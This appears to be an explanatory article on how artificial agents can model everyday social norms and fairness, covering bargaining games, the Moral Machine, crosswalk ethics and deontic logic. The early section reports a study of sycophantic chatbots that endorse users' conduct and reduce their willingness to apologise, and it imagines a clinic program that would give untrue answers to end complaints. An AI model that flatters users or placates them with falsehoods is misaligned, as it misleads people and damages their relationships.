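# Everyday social norms and fairness in artificial agents: how they are modelled and how well the models work

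## What are social norms and fairness, and why would an artificial agent need them?

A social norm is a shared expectation in a group about how to behave in a given situation, usually backed by approval or disapproval. People expect one another to wait in line, return what they borrow and keep their voices down on a train. Many of these expectations concern fairness, or how people should divide gains, costs and burdens among themselves. Everyday norms are the social or moral norms that govern common, low-stakes situations. Computer scientists now study them because people give artificial agents (programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal) tasks that people used to do face to face, such as bargaining over a price or advising a friend.

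AI agents already haggle on people's behalf. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace that the AI company ran in its San Francisco office in December 2025, in which copies of its language model, Claude, traded belongings for 69 employees. The agents closed 186 deals without asking anyone for approval. One participant told his agent that the buyers would be his coworkers, so he wanted people to think of him as "nice and not a haggler". An agent that pursued only the price would bargain hard with those coworkers, and he would still have to work with them afterwards. Hard bargaining might not even get him a better deal. Anthropic found that instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or, after allowing for higher asking prices, on what they sold for. This was one pilot among colleagues, and the results could differ among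 strangers. The problem with pursuing only the price is even clearer when an agent splits a restaurant bill, because the cheapest split for its user is to pay nothing.

Suppose a man has missed his sister's birthday dinner, she is furious, and he asks a chatbot which of them is right. A chatbot designed to satisfy its users could easily say that he is. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven language models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed the user's conduct 49% more often. On posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had voted the writer in the wrong, the models took the writer's side about half the time. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. Those who got the flattering model became roughly 25% more convinced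 that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or mend things. Across the experiments, people trusted the flattering replies more. The models compared included GPT-4o, which is now old, so the rates may have changed, though the effect of flattery on people is less likely to have done so.

The third case is a robot that carries samples across a clinic's waiting room. It takes the shortest path, which runs between a mother and the child she is talking to and then along the front of the queue, and it announces itself loudly enough to wake a sleeping patient. It arrives early and hits nobody, but it breaks rules about how close to stand to someone and how loudly to talk, which no floor plan shows. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) lists these rules alongside those against theft and broken promises.

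In the same clinic, a check-in program moves a man with a bleeding hand ahead of people who have waited an hour, and a woman in the queue asks why. If the program's only goal is to end complaints quickly, it will give whatever reply gets her back to her seat, whether or not it is true. She is owed a reason she could accept, one that would also have put her first if she had been the one bleeding. Without such a reason, the other patients may well decide that they no longer have to keep to the queue.

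All four failures come from the way engineers define an agent. At each moment the world is in some state, and the agent picks an action that moves the world to a new state and yields a reward, a number that measures progress towards the goal. The agent tries to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. For the clinic robot, the state might be the position of every person and chair, the actions its possible moves, and the reward ten points for arriving minus one for every second on the way. The reward doesn't include the mother's annoyance, so the robot cuts through. A language-model agent is a large language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text) set up to take actions towards a goal as well as answer questions. In the office marketplace, the state was roughly the messages in the channel plus the owner's instructions, the actions were listing,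 offering, countering and closing, and the goal was written in plain English instead of as a numerical reward. The training text contains many examples of manners, but that doesn't guarantee that the agent will give them any weight when they get in the way of the goal.

### Norms, sanctions and conventions

A sanction is any response that penalises someone for breaking a norm, from a frown to exclusion. Some social scientists define norms by their sanctions. For the political scientist Robert Axelrod, a norm exists where people regularly act in a certain way and others punish those who do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes several problems with this definition. Some norms carry no sanction, and people often follow norms when they are anonymous and nobody could catch them. Punishing also burdens the punisher, so there has to be some reason why people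 do it. If the reason is a further norm that obliges them to punish, then that norm needs explaining in the same way. The definition also matters in practice for artificial agents, because one that had learned only to avoid punishment would jump the queue whenever nobody would notice.

Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, what people in a group do, from injunctive norms, what they think people ought to do. The two are easy to confuse because they often coincide. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, separated the two in a study of littering. They put handbills on the windscreens of cars in a hospital garage and watched what 139 returning visitors did with them. In a clean garage, 11% dropped the handbill on the floor, compared with 41% when the experimenters had covered the floor with litter. Visitors presumably knew in both cases that littering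 was wrong. In some trials, a stranger secretly working for the experimenters first dropped a handbill in front of the visitor, which drew attention to the state of the floor. Littering then rose to 54% in the dirty garage and fell to 6% in the clean one. Neither change was statistically significant on its own, but the widening of the gap between the two garages was. A program that learned norms by counting what people do would therefore learn to litter if its data came from a dirty garage.

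A convention is a rule that people follow because it suits them to do what everyone else does. Forks go to the left of the plate, and signers in a community use the same sign language. Nobody gains by deviating. For instance, a person who signs in a language of their own will not be understood. Social norms are harder to keep, because following one usually means giving up something the person could have kept by breaking it.

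The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri developed the most influential recent account of why people follow social norms even when tempted to break them. In her view, people prefer to follow a social norm only if they believe both that enough others in the group follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it, perhaps with sanctions for breaking it (a normative expectation). Brushing one's teeth is therefore a habit rather than a social norm, since people would do it regardless of what their neighbours did. How many others count as enough varies by person and by norm.

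For example, two flatmates share a bathroom. Each wants it clean but would prefer the other to clean it. The table ranks the four possible outcomes from one flatmate's point of view, first without a norm of sharing the work, then with the norm and the expectations that support it.

| Outcome | No norm | Norm and expectations in place |
|---|---|---|
| Both clean | second | best |
| Only the other cleans | best | third |
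| Neither cleans | third | second |
| Only this flatmate cleans | worst | worst |

Without a norm, each flatmate prefers not to clean whatever the other does, so neither cleans, and both end up worse off than if both had cleaned. This is the prisoner's dilemma of game theory. With the norm, taking advantage of a flatmate who cleans drops from best to third in the ranking, so each does better to clean if the other will and not otherwise. Both cleaning and neither cleaning are then stable outcomes, and which one they get depends on what the flatmates expect of each other. Bicchieri's account does not explain how these expectations arise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

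Expectations can also be wrong. In a 1972 study, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Such mistakes can sustain a norm for years. A norm can also exist without being visible in what people do. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that starving hunters among the Ik people went out alone to avoid sharing their catch, which makes sense only if the duty to share was still in force. Geoffrey Brennan and three co-authors therefore leave behaviour out of their rival definition, under which a norm exists when a significant part of a group holds the relevant attitude and a significant part knows that others hold it. They see the point of a norm as allowing people to hold one another to account. On either view, an observer who records only behaviour will miss some norms and misread others.

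### Moral rules and conventional ones

Pushing a child off a swing and wearing pyjamas to school both break a rule, but they seem to be different kinds of wrong. From the 1970s, the psychologist Elliot Turiel tested whether children see the difference by asking them whether an act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it or if it happened in another school or country, and why it was wrong. On his account, a rule is moral if it holds regardless of authority and place and if people defend it by pointing to harm, injustice or someone's rights. A conventional rule is local, and the people in charge can change it. This sense of "convention" is looser than the one that covers forks and sign languages. Most children sorted the standard examples this way by age four, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*.

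Moral rules are harder to tell apart from conventions in less standard examples. The philosopher Shaun Nichols asked people about a dinner guest who spits in his own glass of water before drinking it. They tended to judge this wrong even if the host had said it was fine, so they treated a rule of table manners like a moral rule. Nichols attributed the result to disgust. Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment and asked whether the spitting affected anyone badly. 71% of participants said that it did, so perceived harm may explain the judgment after all. But when Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues asked both kinds of question about acts such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag, many participants called an act harmless and still treated the rule against it as independent of authority and place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether Turiel's definition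 holds across cultures is still an open question.

The dispute matters less for everyday norms than it might seem, because many of them are part moral and part conventional. The rule against pushing into a clinic queue protects people from an unfair loss, which makes it moral by Turiel's test. Whoever runs the clinic can decide whether people stand in a line or take a numbered ticket. An agent has to treat the queuing method as changeable, and the rule against pushing in as one that the receptionist cannot simply cancel.

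### Equality, equity and need

"Fair" also has more than one meaning. Suppose three flatmates clear out a cellar and sell the contents for $300, after working six hours, three hours and one hour. Under equality, each gets $100. Under equity, which sets shares in proportion to contribution, they get $180, $90 and $30. Under a division by need, whoever is behind with the rent gets the most, however long that person worked. Friends can likewise split a restaurant bill evenly, each pay for what they ordered, or cover someone who has just lost a job.

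The psychologist Morton Deutsch argued that equity is only one of several values that a system of justice may be based on, and that conditions within a group lead it to emphasise one value over another. He expected equality to be the dominant value where people mainly want to stay on good terms. His account fits the even split among friends and the itemised invoice among business partners. It also means that an agent needs to know the relationship between the people, as well as the amounts involved, to judge what is fair.

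### What people do in the dictator and ultimatum games

Economists study fairness with two simple games. In the dictator game, one player decides how to split a sum of money and the other has no say. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests a split and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing.

A purely selfish dictator keeps everything. In the ultimatum game, a selfish responder accepts any amount because it is better than nothing, and a selfish proposer who knows this offers the least possible. In Henrich's (2000) example, where $20 is divided in whole dollars, the proposer should offer $1 and keep $19.

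People in experiments seldom play like this. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers, all with real money, and found that proposers offered 40% of the sum on average. Henrich notes that the most common offer in industrial societies is typically half. Responders rejected only 16% of offers, because most offers were decent. *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis of both games, reports that most responders reject offers of a fifth of the sum or less. Raising the stakes from the smallest in the data to the largest, which came to more than a sixth of a country's yearly income per head, lowered the share offered by less than six percentage points. Most of the pooled results came from students of economics or business, and more than a third came from the United States. Averages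 also differ between societies.

Given these numbers, even a selfish agent has a reason to understand fairness. If more than half of responders refuse $1 out of $20, a proposer who follows the textbook strategy and offers $1 earns less than $9.50 on average, while one who offers an even split earns $10 if the responder accepts.

Fear of rejection doesn't fully explain these offers, because dictators can't be rejected and many still give. *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Cochard and Flage, 2023) cites an earlier meta-analysis in which 64% of dictators gave something and the average gift was 28% of the sum. The average offer in the ultimatum game was 40%, which suggests that proposers offer a good part of that out of regard for fairness and the rest to avoid rejection. The comparison is rough because the two averages come from different sets of experiments.

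Most of these experiments give people a windfall to share, whereas a restaurant bill is a cost. Cochard and Flage gathered 33 studies in which players divided a loss of money, time or comfort. Dictators were somewhat more generous than when they shared gains, and responders in the ultimatum game demanded more to accept an offer. An agent that had learned what people tolerate when they split gains would probably ask them to pay too much of a shared bill.

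## How do everyday norms differ from trolley-style dilemmas?

A robot that breaks an everyday norm, for example by cutting between a mother and her child, annoys people, but much of the research on machine ethics has concerned machines that decide who dies. This research is modelled on the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 in a discussion of abortion and Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Someone can pull a switch and send it down a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Most people say they would pull the switch. The problem is to explain why pushing a person in front of the trolley to stop it seems wrong, when that would also kill one person and save five.

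Self-driving cars seemed to turn the trolley problem into an engineering question. If a car's brakes fail and it cannot save everyone, its software will still steer it somewhere, and somebody has to write or train that software beforehand.

### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used an online game to collect the public's answers to trolley-style dilemmas. Each screen showed a driverless car about to crash, with one outcome if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred, and each session had thirteen scenarios. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people at risk, their age, sex and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

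Because the game shuffled the factors, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than older ones. They cared much less whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and much stronger in a largely Latin American cluster. People in more unequal countries favoured characters of high social status more strongly. All the visitors were volunteers who had come across the site, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as definitive evidence of what a society wants.

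The Moral Machine experiment gave engineers a huge set of moral questions, with records of how people had answered, against which they could score a machine. Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević (2023), in *Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios*, cite a review in which more than half of 238 articles on the ethics of self-driving cars mentioned the trolley case. Researchers have since given the same kind of test to language models. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) tested models from several companies on 27 trolley variants, some of them absurd, and compared their choices with over 100 million human votes. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' agreement with human preferences in the Moral Machine increases with model size in a regular way.

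### What agreement with a survey measures

Three Moral Machine researchers also published a proposal to automate ethical decisions by aggregating people's votes. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) objects that moral dilemmas aren't meant to be used as benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of questions with a way of scoring the answers. To score a program that recognises apples, for example, somebody has to know which pictures show apples. A moral dilemma has no such answer, because philosophers design it not to have one. They change one detail at a time until people's intuitions shift, and then ask what explains the shift. They can conclude at most that if someone judges two cases differently, a particular principle may be why. A car that matches the Moral Machine data would make the choices favoured by the average visitor to a website, and nobody has shown that those choices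 are right.

Someone who doubts that there are moral facts could reply that public opinion is the best standard available. LaCroix accepts that the survey would then be the right tool, but he objects that researchers often present how well a machine predicts opinion as a measure of how ethical it is.

The objection has less force against surveys about everyday norms. A social norm depends on what the people in a group expect of one another, so asking them is an obvious way to find out what it requires. Nobody could work out by reasoning alone that patients in a particular clinic take a numbered ticket. But surveys can't establish whether a norm is good, and LaCroix's argument applies in full to anyone who uses them for that.

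### The crosswalk

In *The everyday ethical challenges of self-driving cars*, published in The Conversation, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich writes that he expected to discuss whose life a car should save when he worked with engineers at Stanford. He was surprised that they spent their meetings on how a car should approach a crosswalk, which he had thought was easy. He came to see the everyday cases as harder and broader.

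Himmelreich (2018) argues in part that a real car may hardly ever face a trolley dilemma, because it would have to be unable to avoid a crash and yet have enough control to choose whom to hit. A car whose systems have all failed can't choose. One that has time to choose may be going slowly enough for its passengers to survive hitting a wall, so the choice is no longer between one death and another. He doesn't claim that the two conditions can never hold together, since that depends on the engineering.

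A self-driving car can face a moral choice at a crosswalk without the coincidence that a trolley-style dilemma requires. Suppose a woman is standing at the kerb looking at her phone. She may be about to cross, waiting for a friend or letting the car pass. A car that stopped for everyone standing near a road would hold up traffic and might be hit from behind, but one that never slowed down would eventually hit someone.

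Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 10,000 people standing at the kerb steps out without looking. A car at full speed hits one in ten of those who do, and a car that slows down hits one in a hundred. Slowing down adds three seconds to the passenger's trip. The chance of a collision is then one in 100,000 at full speed and one in a million at the lower speed. A person who drove past at full speed twice a day would hit someone about once in 137 years, and would probably never think of it as a moral question. A company whose cars meet this situation a million times a day should expect ten collisions a day at full speed and one at the lower speed. Slowing down would also add a total of 833 hours a day to its passengers' trips, or about 93 hours for each collision avoided. Whoever sets the speed has to decide whether it is fair to take that time from passengers to protect pedestrians.

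A habit that hardly matters in one driver becomes a policy when a whole fleet shares it, which Himmelreich calls the challenge of scale. He adds a challenge of specificity. A learner driver understands "slow down", but a programmer has to decide how much, on which streets and at what time of day. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* makes a related argument, that many design choices in the mathematics of these vehicles matter more morally than the trolley problem. Engineers can model the crosswalk as a decision problem in which the car can't observe the woman's intention and has to act on probabilities. The moral choice is then largely how much weight the reward function gives to delay and to risk.

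Copying human drivers wouldn't solve the problem. Himmelreich points to studies in which drivers' readiness to give way varied with the age, race and income of the people crossing, and a car that learned from those drivers could repeat the bias at every crossing. Some pedestrians would also step out whenever they liked once they knew that the cars always stopped, and the one-in-10,000 figure would no longer hold. The law can make things worse, because American courts base damages partly on the income that a victim's dependants lose, which gives manufacturers a reason to make their cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods.

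The crosswalk has higher stakes than most everyday norms, but in other ways it is much closer to them than to the trolley problem.

| Feature | Trolley-style dilemma | Everyday norm |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Someone dies whatever the agent does | Usually annoyance, delay or a small risk |
| Frequency | Very rare | Many times a day |
| Uncertainty | The agent knows what each choice will bring | The agent has to guess what people want and will do |
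| Expectations of others | Play little part in the choice | Largely determine what the norm requires |
| Repetition | A single choice | The same choice again and again, often with the same people |
| Range of options | Two | Open: wait, ask, explain, apologise or offer something else |

Breaking an everyday norm usually has low stakes on any single occasion, but Cecchini and colleagues point out that dramatic situations on the road begin with ordinary bad decisions. A car trained only on emergencies might not recognise a warning sign such as a driver who keeps changing lanes without signalling.

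### What people's moral lives contain

To measure how often moral matters come up outside the laboratory, Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014), in *Morality in everyday life*, prompted 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada on their smartphones five times a day for three days. Each time, they asked whether the person had done, received, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour. People reported such an act in 28.9% of 13,240 replies. If those hours were typical, people would report one for three or four of the twelve hours between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. About half of the acts concerned care or harm, 13.9% fairness and 12.8% honesty.

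The study counted acts, so it doesn't show how often people face a hard choice, and some of the acts were only gossip. It probably also misses most everyday norms. For example, someone who waits twenty minutes in a queue where nobody pushes in has followed a norm but has no act to report.

Relationships matter as well. Hofmann, Brandt and colleagues found in *Moral punishment in everyday life* that people wanted to punish a wrong less when they were closer to the person who did it, and more when they were closer to the victim. The Moral Machine did not vary visitors' relationships to its characters. An agent that advises a family or shares an office has to deal with such ties all the time.

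People also learn little from trolley cases about the character of whoever is acting. Cecchini and colleagues therefore designed six low-stakes traffic scenarios in virtual reality, such as a car approaching a stop sign. Each scenario has eight versions, which vary whether the driver is helpful or harmful, whether the driver obeys a traffic rule, and whether the outcome is good or bad. In a year-long pilot, 125 people, most of them students, tried out the scenarios, which the researchers improved using their comments. The 2023 paper proposes the main experiment without reporting results.

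*Morality on the road* (2025) tested the same idea with written stories and 274 people who had at least a master's degree in philosophy. In one story, a caring or abusive parent is late for the school run and comes to a yellow light. The parent stops or speeds up, and the child either gets to school on time or misses school because of a minor crash. Across this story and another about taking a cat to the vet, obeying the traffic rules raised the average rating by 2.7 points on a ten-point scale, good character by about 2 points and a good outcome by 1.1. On the school run, an abusive parent who stopped at the light scored about the same as a caring parent who sped up (4.7 and 4.6). The philosophers' preferred moral theories made no detectable difference. The cat story on its own showed no significant pattern, so the finding depends heavily on one story about a human driver. It suggests that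 people judge ordinary driving by more than the harm it does, but it doesn't show whether they would judge a driverless car the same way.

### More than two options

When norms conflict in daily life, people usually look for another option. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, added two options to each of 307 two-way dilemmas, about half from film plots and the rest about situations that an AI system might face. One option was a compromise, and the other changed the terms of the problem, for instance by considering someone the original had left out. Five people judged each dilemma, and they favoured an added option in about 60% of cases, whether a person or the language model GPT-5 had written it. Fifteen language models chose an added option 41% of the time when people had written it and 82% of the time when GPT-5 had. People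 and GPT-5 wrote options for different dilemmas, so the gap may have causes other than who wrote them.

For most of these dilemmas, a test with only two answers would have left out the one people preferred. The exception was the film-based dilemmas about safety and security, where people and models rarely chose the added options. Offering only two answers may therefore distort people's judgement less when someone is in danger than in ordinary conflicts where an agent could ask, wait or compromise.

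Ready-made dilemmas are also easier for a machine because they leave out most irrelevant details. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six language models with ordinary people on twelve published scenarios, and then on twelve new scenarios that hid the morally relevant details among irrelevant ones. Nearly 600 people judged pairs of answers in each round. On the published scenarios, every model did as well as the human respondents or better. On the new ones, three of the six did significantly worse at picking out what mattered. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old.

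Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, give a more favourable picture of newer models. They asked models to list what a good analysis of a case should consider, and compared the lists with ones written by philosophers. Three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, compared with 68% to 72% in their ordinary discussions of the same cases, so earlier tests probably underestimated the models' knowledge. But four small models covered 81% to 86%, so the task may not be very demanding. It also starts from a case already written up as a moral problem, whereas the check-in program in the clinic has to pick out the bleeding hand from everything else in the waiting room.

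### What dilemmas are good for

In a real quarrel in a queue, the rule, the reason for breaking it, the harm done and who knows whom are hard to separate. In an invented case, an experimenter can change one of these and keep the rest fixed. In *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Conway concedes that dilemmas don't show whether ordinary people are utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, or deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong even when the consequences are good, but he argues that dilemmas can still be used to study the mental processes behind a judgement. Kahane responds that the dilemmas people care about go far beyond trolleys. The two points are compatible, because changing one factor at a time works just as well on small matters. Psychologists have used this method to study when people accept cutting in line.

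Dilemmas also expose conflicts between principles. In 2017, a German government commission ruled that a self-driving car must not choose between people by age, whereas visitors to the Moral Machine strongly preferred to spare the young. Awad and colleagues warn that a government that follows the commission's rule will have to explain itself when a car sacrifices a child, though they don't conclude that the commission should defer to this preference. Himmelreich, too, accepts that trolley cases revealed something important, namely that most people would be unwilling to use a car that behaves as they think such cars should. Everyday agents may well raise the same conflict if people want other people's bargaining agents to be fair but want their own to win.

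Trolley cases deserve attention even though they are rare. Awad and colleagues argue that society needs to agree on a rule for them however seldom they occur. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* roughly calculates that if people drive 12 trillion miles a year and a trolley case arises once in 12 billion miles, there will be about 1,000 a year. The rate is only assumed, but Himmelreich reasons the same way about scale. This reasoning justifies preparing for trolley cases without making them central, since encounters at crosswalks are far more common.

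LaCroix accepts the use of dilemmas in research on machines, provided that researchers know what they are measuring and that this measurement represents what they want to know. By that standard, the Moral Machine is good evidence of what its visitors prefer when a car has to kill someone, but weak evidence of how a car should approach a crosswalk and almost no evidence of whether an agent would wait its turn.

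## How can a norm be written down so that a machine can reason with it?

An agent that is supposed to wait its turn needs a record of that norm that it can apply to the people in front of it. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) sets out what such a record has to contain. Its definition, like Bicchieri's account, combines what people do with what they expect of one another, and treats a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a given context.

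The record therefore has to cover more than the action. It has to show whether the norm prescribes, prohibits or permits the action (these are the main deontic types). It also has to specify the context. When Malle and colleagues asked people what one should do in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms people listed applied to only one scene. This was early work, and the figure probably depends on how different the scenes were. The agent also needs an estimate of how widely the community shares the norm. Agreement on the eight most common norms for a scene ranged from 94% down to 21%.

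Norms also differ in strength, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", and an agent needs to know these strengths to choose between two norms when it can't obey both. Finally, the norms for a scene seem to form a network, centred on a few that nearly everyone mentions. This organisation matters for computing because a robot that checked every possible action against every norm it knew would take too long to act. It has to use the context to select a short list of norms.

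### A grammar for rules

The political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom introduced a simple format in 1995, in *A Grammar of Institutions*. It splits a rule into five parts. The norm "wait your turn in the queue" could look like this in a clinic:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Attributes (who) | All patients |
| Deontic (may, must or must not) | must |
| Aim (does what) | wait their turn |
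| Conditions (when and where) | when others are already waiting at the desk |
| Or else | or else the receptionist sends them to the back |

A statement with all five parts is a rule. Without the "or else" it is a norm, and without both the "or else" and the "must" it is a shared strategy, which only describes what everybody does. This sense of "norm" is narrower than the usual one, because frowns don't count as an "or else". In Ostrom's 2005 chapter of the same title, an "or else" exists only if the group has decided on the consequence, another rule or norm allows or requires someone to impose it, and someone has the job of watching for breaches. A sign on an office microwave that tells users to clean up their mess is therefore a norm, because anyone who ignores it faces only their own guilt and whatever their colleagues do.

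Ostrom models guilt and social disapproval in game theory by including them in the players' payoffs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient who pushes in gains 10 points from the time saved, but loses 4 to guilt and, if others are watching, 8 to their disapproval. In a full waiting room she would lose 2 points overall, so she waits. If nobody is looking, she would gain 6, so she pushes in. A patient who would lose 12 points to guilt waits in both cases. Separating guilt from disapproval lets a designer see whether an agent will follow the norm when it is alone.

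The format helps the writer of a vague rule notice how much it covers, because a blank under "who" means everyone in the group and a blank under "conditions" means always and everywhere. *The Institutional Grammar* (Siddiki, Brady and Frantz, 2023) describes a revised version that treats "unless" clauses as conditions and can spell out the "or else" as a full statement with its own actor and action. It also has a separate form for definitions, such as "taking a numbered ticket counts as joining the queue". Researchers have used statements in this format to build computer simulations of policies. But the grammar only sorts the parts of a statement, and has no procedure for working out what follows from several statements together or whether two of them conflict.

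### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic provides a procedure for reasoning with norms. It adds to ordinary logic an operator, O, for "it ought to be the case that". Let w stand for "the patient waits her turn" and ¬ for "not". The norm that she ought to wait is written O(w). Prohibition and permission can be defined with the same symbols. An act is forbidden if one ought not to do it, and permitted if it isn't forbidden. A program can therefore derive from O(w) that pushing in, ¬w, is forbidden.

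On the usual interpretation, O(w) is true if the patient waits in every ideal world, meaning every way things could go in which everyone does what they should. This implies that whatever logically follows from what is obligatory is also obligatory, and that nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden. The second principle, called axiom D, lets a program detect contradictory requirements in a rulebook.

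The first principle has an odd consequence. "She waits or she knocks over the chairs" follows logically from "she waits", so if she ought to wait, she ought to wait or knock over the chairs. This is a version of Ross's paradox, one of more than a dozen puzzles listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic*. A program could work around it by ignoring useless conclusions, but the next puzzle is more serious.

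### Duties that arise from a breach

People who push in ought at least to apologise. Philosophers call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only when someone has failed in another duty. Everyday life is full of them: whoever breaks a borrowed cup should replace it, and whoever is going to be late should call. In 1963, the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that the simple logic can't handle them. His example was a man who ought to go and help his neighbours, ought to tell them he is coming if he goes, ought not to tell them if he doesn't go, and in fact doesn't go. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* works through a version with a broken promise. The same puzzle arises in the queue, with a standing for "she apologises for pushing in" and the arrow for "if ... then":

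| Statement | Formula |
|---|---|
| 1. She ought to wait her turn. | O(w) |
| 2. It ought to be that if she waits, she doesn't apologise. | O(w → ¬a) |
| 3. If she doesn't wait, she ought to apologise. | ¬w → O(a) |
| 4. She doesn't wait. | ¬w |

The four statements lead to a contradiction, although they seem compatible. By the first statement she waits in every ideal world, and by the second she doesn't apologise in any ideal world where she waits, so she ought not to apologise, which is written O(¬a). The third and fourth statements together give O(a), that she ought to apologise. Having both obligations breaks axiom D. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so once somebody pushes in, the program can derive any conclusion and its conclusions are worthless.

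One quick fix is to drop axiom D and accept that duties can conflict. The program would still derive that the patient both ought and ought not to apologise, which nobody believes about this case. It would also derive that everything is obligatory, because every statement follows from the contradiction "she apologises and she doesn't".

Another option is to rewrite the second statement as w → O(¬a), so that it has the same form as the third. This removes the contradiction, but in this logic an "if ... then" statement is true whenever its first half is false. Once she has pushed in, "if she waits, she ought not to apologise" is automatically true, and so is "if she waits, she ought to sing". The program can also combine O(w) and O(a) to derive that she ought to wait her turn and apologise for not having waited, a result logicians call the pragmatic oddity.

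### Conditional obligation

The more successful repairs treat "ought, given that" as a single operator. O(a/¬w) means that the patient ought to apologise, given that she doesn't wait. To interpret it, logicians rank worlds from better to worse instead of separating the ideal ones from the rest. In the best worlds, the patient waits and has nothing to apologise for. Worlds where she pushes in and apologises are worse, and worlds where she pushes in and says nothing are worse still. To find out what she ought to do given that she has pushed in, the program ignores the worlds where she waited and picks the best of the rest, in which she apologises. The duty to wait still holds, and no contradiction follows. *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I* (Goble, 2003) studies logics of this kind, including some that allow conflicting obligations.

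The program also needs a rule for when it may drop the "given that" and conclude that she ought to apologise. José Carmo and Andrew Jones allow this once the breach is unavoidable given what the people involved have decided to do. A patient who has decided to push in therefore actually ought to apologise, even if she could still change her mind and wait. Because she could still wait, their system also yields an ideal obligation to wait and not apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings here, and that it is unclear which obligation should guide her. A robot guided only by the actual obligation could decide to push in and conclude that it only had to apologise. It seems more natural to have one kind of obligation that applies at different times. This suits an agent that acts step by step, since it ought to wait as long as it still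 can and apologise once it has pushed in. Temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "until", can express this order.

Logicians have developed several such systems. The handbook chapter *Deontic Logic* calls "standard deontic logic" a misnomer because that system is no longer considered standard.

### Exceptions and priorities

The man with the bleeding hand causes a different problem. Suppose the program contains the rule "if others are waiting ahead of a patient, he ought to wait". In ordinary logic, extra information never cancels a conclusion, so the rule still applies when the patient is bleeding. Adding a second rule that lets bleeding patients go first creates a contradiction.

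A programmer can't write every exception into a rule such as "patients ought to wait unless they are bleeding". People also go ahead when they have fainted, when the receptionist has called them back to sign a form, or when the person in front waves them through. Worse, the program would have to establish that none of the listed exceptions applied before it could ask anyone to wait.

Defeasible rules avoid this. A defeasible rule supports its conclusion unless a stronger rule defeats it, so the program can apply it without first ruling out every exception. For the clinic, three rules in rising order of priority might be:

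1. If others are waiting ahead of a patient, he ought to wait.
2. If he is bleeding, he may go first.
3. If the wound is only a scratch, he ought to wait.

The program collects the rules whose conditions hold, checks them for conflicts and discards the lower-priority rule in each conflict. When new information shows that the man is bleeding, the program withdraws its conclusion that he ought to wait. If a nurse then reports that he has only a scratch, it concludes again that he ought to wait.

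Giving priority to the more specific rule doesn't settle every conflict. A rule about noise and a rule about helping a confused patient may conflict even though neither is a special case of the other. Malle and colleagues suggest resolving such conflicts by how strongly the community demands each norm. They replace the yes-or-no operator with a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 optional and 1 prescribed, and attach it to an action and a context together. A range around the number can show how far people agree. An agent that can't satisfy every norm would then break the ones that people insist on least, but the number doesn't show why one norm matters more than another. Other researchers represent exceptions with networks of preferences, or have agents weigh arguments for and against complying.

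A program needs to represent exceptions to a norm separately from breaches of it, even though in both cases somebody goes ahead of the queue. A man who goes first because he is bleeding has done nothing wrong, but a woman who pushes in has broken a norm that still applies to her. A program that recorded both only as "did not wait" would either demand an apology from him or excuse her.

### Rules that nobody can break

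A designer can also make it impossible for the patient to push in. The clinic could install a gate that opens only for the next ticket number, or write the check-in program so that it can't call patients out of order. Computer scientists call this regimentation. The alternative is enforcement, where agents can break the rule but somebody may notice and respond.

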